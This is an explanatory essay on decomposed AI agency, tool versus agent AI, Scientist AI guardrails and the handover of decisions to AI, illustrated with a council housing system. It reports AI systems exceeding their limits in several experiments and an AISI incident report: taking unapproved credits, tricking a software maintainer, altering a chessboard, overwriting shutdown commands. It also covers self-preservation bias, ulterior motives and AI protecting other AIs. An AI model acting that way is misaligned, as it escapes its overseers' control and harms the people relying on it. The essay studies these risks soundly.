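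No dimension corresponds to loyalty or authority, because these are relations between an agent and a principal. Suppose the council and a private landlord run identical copies of the housing software, with the same tools and the same amount of supervision. The two copies have the same profile, but only the council's copy has authority to sign leases for the council. If the supplier made a secret deal to favour certain landlords, the council would lose a reason to trust the software, even though the software's capacities could stay unchanged. If the council lowered its rent limit to £900 by sending the supplier a letter, the software would still be able to sign leases at £1,000 until someone changed the signing tool, but it would no longer have permission to.

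## Splitting an agent into goals, awareness, planning and means of action

An agency profile treats the housing software as one system, but its policy, files, language model and signing tool all come from different places. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas proposed in 2024 that we pay more attention to this kind of separation. People are unitary agents, meaning that nobody can take out a person's goals or planning ability and use them somewhere else. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think we too easily assume that AI agents will also be unitary.

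Cotton-Barratt and Douglas expect any effective agent to have four features, which they illustrate with someone who wants a cup of tea. The tea is her goal. She has situational awareness because she knows where she is, where the kettle is and how to make tea. Her planning capacity lets her work out that she should go downstairs and put the kettle on, and her hands and legs give her the implementation capacity to do it. In a person these features may be thoroughly tangled, but separate components can also supply them, as long as some scaffolding connects the components. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas use "scaffolding" more broadly than engineers do, to include arrangements between people, such as the incentives that keep an executor faithful to a will.

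They treat planning capacity as a function:

action = P(situation, goal)

P takes a description of a choice and a goal, and returns a description of an action that would serve the goal reasonably well. A route planner is a simple case. If we change the destination but not the traffic, it gives us another route, and it has no destination of its own. But route planning is a narrow skill, and it is much less clear that something could plan well for almost any purpose without having goals of its own.

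### Four ways to share the work

People already divide agency among themselves, and Cotton-Barratt and Douglas pick out four common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Human example | The party served supplies | The other party supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning adviser | A coach | Goal, awareness, means of action | Planning |
| Planning oracle | A board acting for a firm | Goal, means of action | Awareness, planning |
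| Agentic tool | An employee with a brief | Goal, broad awareness | Local awareness, planning, means of action |
| Autonomous agent for a passive party | An executor | Goal | Awareness, planning, means of action |

A coach knows only what her client tells her, so a client who leaves out something important will get a plan that fits the description but not the actual situation. A board of directors, by contrast, brings its own knowledge to the firm. The firm is a legal entity with a purpose, which Cotton-Barratt and Douglas take to be shareholder value, and with formal powers such as appointing a chief executive, but the board has to make its decisions. The board may also rely on employees or a headhunter for information, so a single feature, such as awareness, can come from several parties.

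An employee who builds a website to a brief needs to notice that the company's photographs are too large and do something about it, but she doesn't need to know why the company wants a website. An executor has the most to do, because a dead person can supply only their wishes. If the executor misreads the will, its author can't point out the mistake, whereas a client can ignore her coach's plan.

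### The housing agent in parts

Most of the housing agent's goal comes from the council's allocation policy. Some comes from the model's developer, because training affects how the model fills gaps in the policy. Awareness comes from the applications, the list of empty flats, the replies from doctors, and what the model learned in training, such as how stairs affect people with bad knees. The model does the planning. The signing tool provides the means of action, but it works only because the council owns the flats and can grant tenancies. The scaffolding includes the supplier's wrapping program and the office rule that lets leases go through unless the official objects.

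This arrangement is closest to an agentic tool. If the council took away the signing tool and had the official sign the leases herself, the same model with the same files would become a planning oracle. If the councillors forgot about the policy and nobody read the logs, the software would be more like an executor. Neither change would alter the model, so we could not identify the arrangement by examining the model alone.

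Dividing up the office also helps when something goes wrong. Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair gets a third-floor flat in a building without a lift. The policy may give no weight to access, her file may not mention the wheelchair, or the model may have planned badly despite having all the information. The council can correct the policy and the files itself, but it would need the supplier to fix or replace the model.

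### Ulterior motives and plain limits

People who take advice often worry about the adviser's other goals. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas call such goals ulterior motives when they distort the plans the adviser produces. A developer could build an ulterior motive into an AI planner on purpose, or training could produce one by accident.

A simple model shows why an ulterior motive might be hard to notice. Let G(a) be how well an action serves the user's goal, and H(a) how well it serves some other goal that the user knows nothing about. An honest planner picks the action with the highest G(a). A planner with an ulterior motive picks the action with the highest

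G(a) + w × H(a)

where w is the weight it gives to the other goal. Suppose the council asks how to clear its backlog. Hiring a clerk would score 80 for the council's purposes, and giving the software direct access to hospital records would score 79. If more access scores 10 on the hidden goal and w is 0.2, the second plan wins by 81 to 80. The council loses only one point, and has little chance of finding out why.

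A planner can also be biased without an ulterior motive. Some friends, for example, would never suggest breaking the law. This rules out some plans, but it doesn't push the remaining ones towards any particular outcome. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think such limits are much less worrying than ulterior motives, because they are unlikely to turn into active power-seeking.

### The case for planning without goals

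People often plan for goals they don't have, which is one reason to think that planning can be separated from goals. A householder can work out how she would break into her own house, and a general can work out what the enemy should do next. Good therapists set their own interests aside and help their clients get what the clients want.

These examples show that a planner can keep its own goals out of a plan, but not that it could plan without having any. The householder still has a goal, since he thinks like a burglar only to keep burglars out. But the council may only need a planner whose goals, if it has any, don't affect the plans.

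Holden Karnofsky described software that seems to meet even the stronger requirement. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern that argues against him, quotes his account. In Karnofsky's view, tools and agents both work out which action would score best on some measure, but a tool displays the result and an agent carries out the action. For example, Google Maps scores several routes and shows you the best, and it has no goal that tricking you into taking a particular route would serve. Karnofsky thought that very capable AI systems could work in the same way.

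Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) offers a broader alternative to the picture of advanced AI as a single mind with a goal. It describes AI systems by how people produce them and by the services they provide. It defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Software that ranks the applicants for one flat and then stops would be a service. Software with a standing instruction to keep every flat occupied would be closer to the open-ended agent that Drexler contrasts with services. His approach still allows people to build agents, as one kind of product among many.

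Drexler's critics say he neglected general-purpose models, which can do thousands of tasks that he seemed to expect separate systems to do. This criticism weakens his forecast more than his recommendation. The council can still give a general model one job at a time and limit how long it runs and what it may use.

### Scientist AI

The most developed design for intelligence without agency is Scientist AI, proposed by a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) holds that how much agency a system has depends on its intelligence, its goal-directedness and its affordances, meaning the range of actions open to it. Someone with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but would only explain observations and estimate probabilities.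 The group wants people to use it for research, including on how to build safer AI, and as a guardrail that checks what AI agents propose to do.

Predictions can change what they predict, as when an election forecast affects how people vote. A system could therefore, in principle, steer events by choosing its forecasts. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system to predict what would happen if it didn't exist or had no influence.

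*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design more formally. The core of the design is the Predictor, a program that estimates how likely a statement is to be true in a given context. Two features of its training are meant to keep it from acquiring goals.

The first concerns how the training data presents what people write. If a man writes that he would do anything to stay alive, a language model learns to continue the text as he might, and may pick up some of his attitude. The Predictor's data would instead record that a certain man wrote this on a certain date. The Predictor then has to explain his wish to live, as it would any other fact, and has no reason to copy it.

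The other feature is that training ignores what happens when anyone uses the Predictor's answers, so it never rewards an answer for pleasing a user or leading to a good result. Bengio and colleagues argue that this makes a dangerous Predictor unlikely. To do serious harm through its answers, a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger of many different actions in a coordinated way. If it were equally likely to overestimate or underestimate harm on each question, and its errors were independent, it would underestimate harm on all of 20 questions only about once in a million times. Their proof is much more general, but it also relies on harmful coordination being rare to begin with and on nothing in training rewarding it.

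Any agency the system needs would come from separate, readable code, which the Predictor checks. If p is the predicted probability of harm when the system releases an answer or takes an action, and q is the probability when it holds back, the guardrail blocks the step if

log(p / (1 − p)) − log(q / (1 − q)) > α

where α is a threshold that people choose. If p is 2% and q is 1%, the difference is about 0.70 with natural logarithms, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the step and a threshold of 1 would not. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch and has to wait until the predicted consequences pass such a check.

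Bengio and colleagues clearly state the proof's limits. They specify what sorting the training data must achieve but don't provide a finished method. The proof covers hidden goals in the Predictor, but not honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. My toy calculation also assumed that errors are unrelated. If the records leave out most evictions, the Predictor may underestimate the risk of eviction every time, which would make its errors related even without a goal behind them.

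Bengio and colleagues also conceded in 2025 that people could turn Scientist AI into an agent. Someone would only have to keep asking it what to do next to achieve some goal, carry out the answers and report back what happened. A short program could do this. The result would be a decomposed agent whose goal was found only in the line of text that stated it. Using a planner with no goals of its own therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole system has none, although it does let people read what the goal is.

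### Why tools may turn into agents

Gwern's first argument against tool AI is economic. When a person has to approve each step, her speed limits the process. If the official's checks take up half the time needed for each lease, software that did the rest instantly could only double the speed. People may also stop contributing much to the decisions. In advanced chess, where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters once chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change. The argument is convincing about what people will want to buy, but it doesn't show that a planner must have goals, since the council could connect a planner with no goals directly to its signing tool.

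Another argument is that agents learn better because they can choose what data to get. For example, a medical trial can yield more information from the same number of patients if it focuses on the treatments that are hardest to assess. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as capable as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act and behave like a tool. This holds if the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps, but the proof doesn't establish the size of the advantage, which might be tiny. One reply is that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a fixed body of data, and that engineers can then add a thin layer of agency to the model. This reply was easier to defend before developers began to rely heavily on training that rewards correct results.

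Good planning also includes deciding what to find out, which ties awareness to goals. Suppose one applicant for a flat has 70 points and another has 50, and a missing doctor's letter could give the second applicant 10 more. The letter can't change the result, so nobody needs to ask for it. If the gap were 5 points, the letter could decide who gets the flat. A separate component that gathered information without knowing the policy would waste time on some letters and miss others. *orthogonality is expensive* makes a related point about goals and intelligence, arguing that full generality takes so many resources that real systems will specialise to some extent. These are good reasons to expect a system with separate parts to perform somewhat worse. But a planner that asks for the letter because of the council's policy is still pursuing the council's goal.

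*Tools want to become agents* describes a tool that has to find the best plan using all its controller's resources, including the tool itself, which may be cleverer than anything else available. So if the council asks how to fill its flats faster, the best plan may really be to let the software sign the leases. The council would struggle to tell whether this was honest advice or came from an ulterior motive, because both could produce the same recommendation.

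*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a way to tell them apart. In its test, a model compares two systems using the same performance figures, once in the role of the system in use and once in the role of its possible replacement. An unbiased adviser should recommend the same system both times. The test counts how often the model recommends keeping the current system when it plays that system but replacing it when it plays the replacement. An inconsistent adviser would also reverse itself sometimes, so it would help to subtract the reversals that go against the model's apparent interest. With 30 self-serving reversals and 8 of the opposite kind in 100 pairs, the net figure would be 22%.

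Most worryingly, training a planner to be effective may give it goals. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Bengio and colleagues see two ways this could happen. A model that learns by imitating people may pick up human drives, such as the drive to survive. Training that rewards results may then favour whatever helps to get them, whether or not anybody intended it.

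### Evidence on instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps achieve something else. Staying switched on, for example, helps with nearly any task. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, capable agents with very different final goals will therefore tend to seek some of the same things, including survival and resources. Instrumental goals are different from ulterior motives. The housing software that logged in to Marta's clinic was pursuing an instrumental goal, but it did so to get a letter the council wanted.

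Early experiments produced striking results that are hard to interpret. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes AI agents that occasionally altered the chessboard when playing a much stronger program, especially after someone told them they couldn't win by normal play. In another experiment, models working through maths problems sometimes overwrote a command to shut down. But *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports that later analysis suggests ambiguous instructions explain much of the resistance to shutdown.

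The researchers tried to avoid this problem in their own experiment. They gave ten models seven realistic office tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a cloud service was about to run out of money. The model could cut costs, ask for more money, or take credits from another team without the required approval. The researchers made eight versions of each task and ran each version three times per model, for 1,680 runs in all.

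The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Their use of it rose from 4 of 210 runs in the ordinary version to 37 of 210 when the researchers blocked the official route. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. In versions where the rules permitted the shortcut, making it useless for the task lowered its use by 7.6 percentage points, which suggests that the models used it partly because it helped them complete the task.

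Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none in 168 runs each, though a true rate of about 2% could still produce that result. When the official route to saving the cloud service was blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. So a model can be capable of completing nearly all of these tasks and still stop when the only way to continue is to break a rule.

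These results are evidence of instrumental behaviour but not of ulterior motives. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 cases and found that in 83 of them the model used a shortcut to try to do the assigned task. In 74 of those, it had tried the official route first. They found no coherent strategy against the user's interests, though they stress that a model's goals can't be determined from its behaviour alone.

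A more serious case is the test in which Mythos 5 tried to trick a software maintainer. The AI Security Institute's own *Incident Report* (August 2026) says that AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The Institute (AISI) found no evidence that the actions caused harm, and says the agents were trying to complete the task it had set them. Errors in the instructions had sometimes led an agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules, but some agents also broke the rules when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

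Fourie reads this as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, which seems right. It is weak evidence about how often this happens, because AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. AISI is also unsure how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test. But if AISI's explanation is correct, removing ulterior motives from a planner would not stop it from recommending dangerous means, so the council would still need to check the plans.

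Some reported behaviour is harder to explain this way. *AI Safety* mentions models that broke safety rules to protect other AI systems. This doesn't seem to help with any goal a user gave them, and *AI Safety* suggests that they may be imitating human drives, which would be closer to an ulterior motive. However, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that tests of this behaviour often put models under special kinds of pressure, so we may learn little about ordinary use from the results.

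### Does training for results instil aims?

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* by following one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. The model learned first from example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally from rewards that an automatic checker gave for correct results in fields such as maths and programming. At 16 points during training, the researchers gave it the same 76 prompts on topics such as avoiding shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. Another model judged whether each reply contained instrumental reasoning.

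| Point in training | Replies with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 25.0% |
| After learning from comparisons | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of training for results | 46.1% |
| End of training for results | 11.8% |

The last figure was less than half the first, which suggests that rewarding results does not always make a model more inclined to seek power. Much of the early rise also came before the training for results had begun. A larger model in the same family showed a similar fall between the first and last stages, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

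The exact percentages are unreliable. A second judge agreed with the first on about 69% of replies on average but only 55% at the peak, not much better than a coin toss. The researchers also cut replies off at a fixed length, which could matter if the model learned to reason for longer before it answered. More importantly, survival and resources don't help a model solve a maths problem in one reply. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that this sort of training may create less pressure to seek power than other reinforcement learning. The result is good evidence against the claim that every kind of training for results instils such aims, but it is little evidence about training on tasks that last for days and reward an agent for getting more access.

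### A test that could settle the dispute

None of these studies compares a strong planner that learned only to predict with an equally large one that learned from results. Researchers could give both the same situations and goals, and have the same separate program carry out their plans. They could measure how well the plans worked on long and varied tasks, and whether the plans leaned towards anything nobody had asked for.

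Problems with two almost equally good plans would be the best place to look for bias in a planner. The researchers could write 1,000 problems in which both plans serve the goal equally well, but one also gives the planner more access or less supervision. If a planner chose that plan 600 times, chance would be a very poor explanation. It might still have learned that access is generally useful, so the researchers should also include problems in which some other system would get the access. Favouring access whoever gets it would be a habit, perhaps a bad one, while favouring it only for itself would be much more like an ulterior motive.

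Suppose the predictor's plans worked as well as its rival's and didn't favour its own access or survival, even as researchers made it more capable and gave it problems that didn't look like tests. That would be strong evidence that a system can plan without goals of its own. The sceptics would be right if the plans of every planner above a certain level of skill favoured its own access or survival, however it had learned to plan. If the predictor showed no such bias but planned somewhat worse, the council would have to decide how many extra weeks families should wait for flats so that it could have a planner it trusted.

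## What people give up when AI agents decide

A planner with no goals of its own could still end up choosing the council's tenants if the official signed whatever it recommended. Whether the council can trust its software is therefore a separate question from whether the council still makes the decisions. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a 2026 draft from the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios about AI, distinguishes two kinds of handover on this basis.

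### Handing over decisions and handing over trust

In a decision handover, AI systems make the decisions in practice, even if people formally approve them. In a trust handover, people rely on AI systems that could seriously harm them, so their safety depends on the systems not choosing to do so.

People can hand over trust and decisions to an AI agent in small ways. A programmer who lets an agent write most of her code has handed over some trust if the agent could hide security flaws that she would never notice. She has handed over decisions if she states only the general goal and accepts with a keystroke any suggestion that isn't obviously absurd.

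The draft takes its large-scale examples from the group's earlier scenario, AI 2027. In September 2027, thousands of copies of a system called Agent-4 help to run an AI company's network security and are designing their own successor. If they are disloyal, they could plausibly gain control of the world. But they keep obeying orders for months, so people have handed over trust but not yet decisions. In another version of the story, a system built to obey a human committee negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart by itself. The committee raises no objection. Whenever it objected in the past, the system patiently explained why the objection was wrong, and the committee changed its mind.

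The committee could still say no. The draft compares this position to that of a child king who lets a vizier run his kingdom. The king has final authority, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour would learn more by studying the vizier's mind. Similarly, the housing official can stop any lease, but a family that wants to know its chances of getting one would do better to study the software.

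People could also let AI systems make decisions without trusting them, if other systems and human monitors watched them so closely that they could do no serious harm. According to the draft, this is hard to imagine on a large scale. It is easier to imagine in a case like the council's, where software could pick every tenant and auditors could check each choice against the policy before anyone got a key.

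One reader of the draft objected that "trust handover" has no clear threshold. A company's employees could ruin it if they all decided to, and its board spends little time watching them, but we don't usually say that the shareholders have handed over trust. The draft itself counts a world in which rival companies' AI systems all check each other as an extreme case of trust handover, because the systems could still collude. Yet it also suggests that AI systems watching each other might be a way to avoid trust handover altogether. Two people could therefore disagree about whether trust handover is inevitable while agreeing on all the facts.

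This seems right about the label, and the draft does say that both handovers are matters of degree. It would be clearer to say which systems would have to act together, how much harm they could do, and how likely someone is to stop them. For example, we could ask how many flats the software could misallocate before anyone noticed, which has an answer even if the question of whether we have handed over trust does not.

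### Deciding on the basis of AI briefings

Another reader asked about a president who makes all his own decisions but bases them on briefings that an AI system has written. The reader called this "epistemic handoff" and suspected that it was really a handover of decisions. We can call it a handover of judgement. Suppose the official picked every tenant herself but read only the software's one-page summaries. If a summary did not mention that an applicant uses a wheelchair, she might send him to a third-floor flat. Her right of veto would not help, because she would see nothing to object to.

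Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, include something similar among the ways groups of people could lose control of their decisions. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide, to study which coalitions within a group can settle a question. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Boudreaux, describes three mechanisms: automation can remove people from a decision, AI systems can in effect become members of the deciding group, or an AI system can control the agenda, so that people choose freely among options it has selected.

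People can give up votes or control of the agenda to AI systems, and the effects differ. In a hypothetical panel of five officials who choose tenants by majority vote, any three or more can settle a case. That makes 16 possible winning groups: ten of three people, five of four, and the whole panel. If an AI system takes one seat, only 5 of the 16 groups consist entirely of people. If AI systems take two seats, only one does, and if they take three, people can't decide any case by themselves. If software instead controls the agenda by picking three of 40 applicants for the panel to discuss, all 16 groups remain and people still cast every vote, but the other 37 applicants have no chance.

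A model like this can show how people might lose control and what to count, but not how far this has happened anywhere. Neither the interview nor the model includes measurements from real organisations. Moon and Boudreaux say no widely accepted metrics exist. Boudreaux suggests watching trends such as how much time people have to decide, how many tasks an AI system handles, and how often people override its recommendations.

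### Why a low veto rate proves nothing by itself

If the official never uses her veto, the council can't tell whether she agrees with the software or has stopped checking its decisions. To find out, the council has to know what she would have decided without the software.

Suppose the council takes 100 old cases, each a choice between two families. Its officials first judge them from the original papers, without seeing the software's picks or summaries. They disagree with the software in 20 cases. After reading its advice, they switch to the software's choice in 18 of those cases and keep their own in 2.

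The final decisions alone would show that the officials in the test overrode the software 2% of the time, but not that they gave way in 90% of their disagreements with it. Officials who disagreed with the software in only 2% of cases and never gave way would have the same override rate.

The test also gives figures for the comparison with the vizier. Someone could predict the final decision correctly in 98 of 100 cases from the software's picks, and in 82 from the officials' first judgements. Only the 20 disputed cases show which is the better predictor, and in 18 of them the final decision matched the software's pick.

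The officials may have been right to switch, since the software might have taken into account a letter that they had missed. The council could ask experienced letting officers to judge the 18 cases without seeing the officials' first answers or the software's. If the officers agreed with the software in 16 cases, the officials were mostly correcting their own mistakes, but if they agreed with it in 9, switching did not improve the decisions overall. The council could also include some recommendations that it knew were wrong and check whether the officials followed those too.

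A high veto rate would prove little either, because an official who wanted to look busy could veto every tenth lease at random.

Letting software make decisions can be reasonable, just as a young king may be wise to listen to his vizier. People who think something valuable is lost have at least five separate concerns, and answering one may not address the others.

### An honest agent may want different things

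The AI Futures Project imagines a charity's board choosing a chief executive. One candidate would never lie to the board or plot against its members, and would leave if they dismissed her. But she might have different values or be more willing to take risks, and so lead the charity in a direction they never intended. The housing software could be just as honest and still fill the gaps in the council's policy badly, for example by favouring tenants who are sure to pay the rent when the council would rather take a chance on someone in greater need.

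An AI system's tendencies matter more when many organisations use it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that a few companies and models may in effect make decisions that millions of different people used to make. An overcautious letting officer affects one city, but an overcautious model used by 300 councils would affect all of them. The paper points out that voters can remove a president who takes more risks than they like, but may have no such power over an AI system, and may not even know what it did or why.

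The best reply is that an honest and obedient agent is the easiest kind to correct. The board can ask its chief executive what she plans to do and tell her to do something else. The council can ask the software to list every case in which the policy left it a choice. The council can then read how the software chose and rewrite the policy.

I find this reply convincing as long as somebody reads the list. Each choice may look reasonable on its own, and the leaning may show only when someone compares several hundred choices with what the council would have done. Even if the agent answers every question truthfully, people may not think to ask the right one.

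### Institutions serve people partly because they need them

People could lose influence even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems can't run without human work and thought, which creates an incentive to keep people alive, educated and reasonably content.

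In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour for over a century. People usually have money to spend because somebody needs their work. If AI systems do that work instead, people lose their wages and the power to strike. A government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits has less reason to care what those people think. The companies can use their money to influence the laws that might have protected workers, and a company that keeps people in charge may lose out to competitors that don't.

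Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer, perhaps through benefits or shares, while controlling less and less of what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses can outbid them for land and energy.

One good reply is that societies already look after many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners and people with severe disabilities. Laws protect them, other people care about them, and many of them vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one since, although oil money could have made its government less dependent on its citizens. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), which also warns of collective disempowerment, stresses that giving up decisions to AI systems is not inevitable and would result from choices people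 make together.

These examples show that people have protections other than being needed, but not that those protections would last if people were no longer needed. Pensioners have children whose work still matters, and Norway still needs Norwegians to run its schools and its army. Kulveit and colleagues observe that nobody has ever seen a society that could do without human labour, so history is weak evidence on either side.

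Expert opinion doesn't settle the matter. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts about 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The worst was a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

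On average, the experts gave an 18% chance (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) that AI would cause a catastrophe within five years by concentrating power and wealth, if companies and governments carried on as before. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimate fell to 11%. "Overreliance and unsafe use", a category that fits an official who stops checking, ranked 20th out of 24 for severity, but eighth when all the experts named the three risks that concerned them most.

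These figures summarise the beliefs of experts whom Saeri and colleagues did not choose for their forecasting record. They acknowledge that people already worried about AI may have been more willing to take part. The category about power also covers power that passes to companies or small groups of people, not just to AI systems. Most importantly, five years is a short time for a gradual process, and Saeri and colleagues concede that their scale of harm may suit attacks better than slow social change. The low rank for overreliance is therefore weak evidence about how much harm it will do over the next thirty years.

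### People form their values by deciding

A councillor may find out what she thinks about sickness and overcrowding when she has to choose whether a sick woman or an overcrowded family gets a home. She may also find that the council's points system no longer matches what she believes. If software makes all such choices well, she may never find out either of these things.

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that people would lose their autonomy, which is essential, even if AI systems always acted in their interests. Autonomy here means self-government, a person's capacity to determine the course of her own life. Krook compares the loss to conservatorship, in which a guardian decides for someone who can't manage her own affairs. If AI systems chose better than we do in every area of life, each of us would have to either submit to their decisions or make our own and do worse. Krook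 holds that no reward could make up for losing our autonomy.

That seems too strong as a claim about every loss of control, since a patient who accepts an anaesthetic rightly gives up much of their control for an hour. People can also stop following advice, whereas they can't simply leave a conservatorship. The best reply is that people can hand over choices that teach them nothing and spend the time they save on choices that do teach them something. A woman who lets software file her tax return may think harder about how to bring up her children. Boudreaux, who worries about lost agency, says his own has grown in many ways because AI lets him build programs and simulations he could never make before.

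This reply assumes that people will keep the formative choices for themselves, and there is some evidence on whether they do. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest, from "none" to "severe", for their potential to give the user false beliefs, replace her moral judgements, or take over actions that ought to express her values.

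They illustrate these with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might tell her the forest is only scrub. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into caring less about wildlife. Or it might draft a public comment for her that doesn't say what she thinks.

Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Rates were much higher on personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Some users asked what to say to a romantic partner, apparently sent the chatbot's words unchanged, and came back for the next message.

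Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values. Some of them had sent messages that Claude drafted and later wrote things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case in which a user had taken on a moral judgement that wasn't their own. But their method could detect this only if the user said so in the same conversation, and people may not notice that their values have shifted.

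A separate sample contained over 500,000 user-rated conversations from the year to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, and users gave them a thumbs-up more often than average. So people may like the conversations that put their judgement most at risk. The rise is harder to interpret, because the models changed during the year, and the people who left ratings and what they were willing to reveal may have changed too.

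The study covers one company's product, and several of the researchers, including Sharma and McCain, worked for that company or with people who did. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's over 95% of the time, a lenient standard on a four-level scale. More importantly, the study covered single conversations, so it can't show whether the same people would have chosen better alone or with a friend's advice. It also provides little evidence about agents that sign leases while nobody is talking to them. It does show that some people hand over very personal choices, though this doesn't happen in most conversations.

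### Rules that people can follow and barriers they can't cross

A related argument in legal philosophy concerns choices that people never get to hand over, because someone has designed them away. *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency* (Lucy, 2024) contrasts two ways of controlling behaviour. Law sets rules and attaches consequences, on the assumption that people can understand a rule, think about it and change their conduct in response. Technological management, an idea Lucy takes from Roger Brownsword, means designing products, places and processes so that people can't do the unwanted thing, or taking people out of the process altogether. Fences and vehicle immobilisers are old examples, and networked software makes far more of this control possible.

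Lucy concludes that moving from law to technological management will reduce the amount of human agency in the world. He means this literally, because he thinks agency can be quantified.

The council's £1,000 rent limit illustrates his objection. If the limit is only a rule, and the one flat free for a homeless family costs £1,010, the official can break it and explain why afterwards. If the signing tool enforces the limit, she has no decision to make or explain. Over the years she may stop asking whether the limit is a good one. The objection applies to barriers that restrict people. A barrier that restricts only the software takes no choice away from the official, as long as she can still sign a lease herself.

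The best reply is that a barrier can give one person more agency than it takes from another. An immobiliser stops a thief from stealing a car, but it also lets the owner drive to work, so counting only the thief's lost options would misstate its effect on agency. The reply is weaker for the rent limit, because the barrier stops the official from doing something she might have had good reason to do, and a rule could save the money nearly as well.

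### Reviewers may lose the skill to review

The official can catch the software's mistakes only if she knows what a good allocation looks like, and she learned that by making allocations. Krook argues that people who hand over their decisions will become worse at critical thinking and at deciding, but does not measure this. Kulveit and colleagues add that the loss may start early. A trainee who expects software to do the job in five years has little reason to spend those years learning it, and her employer has little reason to pay for her training. The skill could then disappear before the software can replace it.

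Sharma and colleagues reply that losing a skill isn't always a loss of power. Hardly anyone can now navigate by the stars, and people with satellite navigation are no worse off. In their view, a lost skill matters if people need it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on them. This is a good reply for many skills, but not for the skill of checking the software, which the official needs in order to see accurately what the software has done. A better reply for her is that people keep the skills they practise. Officials who regularly judged some cases unaided, as in the test, would keep theirs, and the council would learn how often they disagreed with the software.

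Practice is harder to arrange when AI systems produce more work than people can read. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development, and offers internal company evidence. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck as Claude produces more of the code. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

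The figure for code is little evidence of who decides, since a typist may type every word of a novel without choosing any of them. The figure for research that Claude led is more relevant, but Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and a person may still have chosen the tasks that Claude led. If review is the constraint, people are presumably still doing it, though the company has an obvious reason to want less of it. None of these figures measures whether reviewers catch mistakes, or how often they would have decided differently if they had not seen Claude's version first.

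### Early choices may become permanent

Most of these losses would matter less if people could easily reverse them. Boudreaux gives three reasons why they might not. AI systems that had control would have to agree to give it back. People might no longer have the skills to take over. And once many organisations had built their procedures around AI systems, removing those systems would be slow and expensive.

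Some writers describe the largest version of this concern as a choice transition, the change to a world in which somebody steers the long-run course of history. So far, nobody has. Nobody in 1870 set out to cause climate change, for example. People can't see far enough ahead, and they can't coordinate well enough to act on what they do see. AI might help with both foresight and coordination. A person, a group or an AI system that could foresee new forces and shape them before they grew strong might keep its influence indefinitely.

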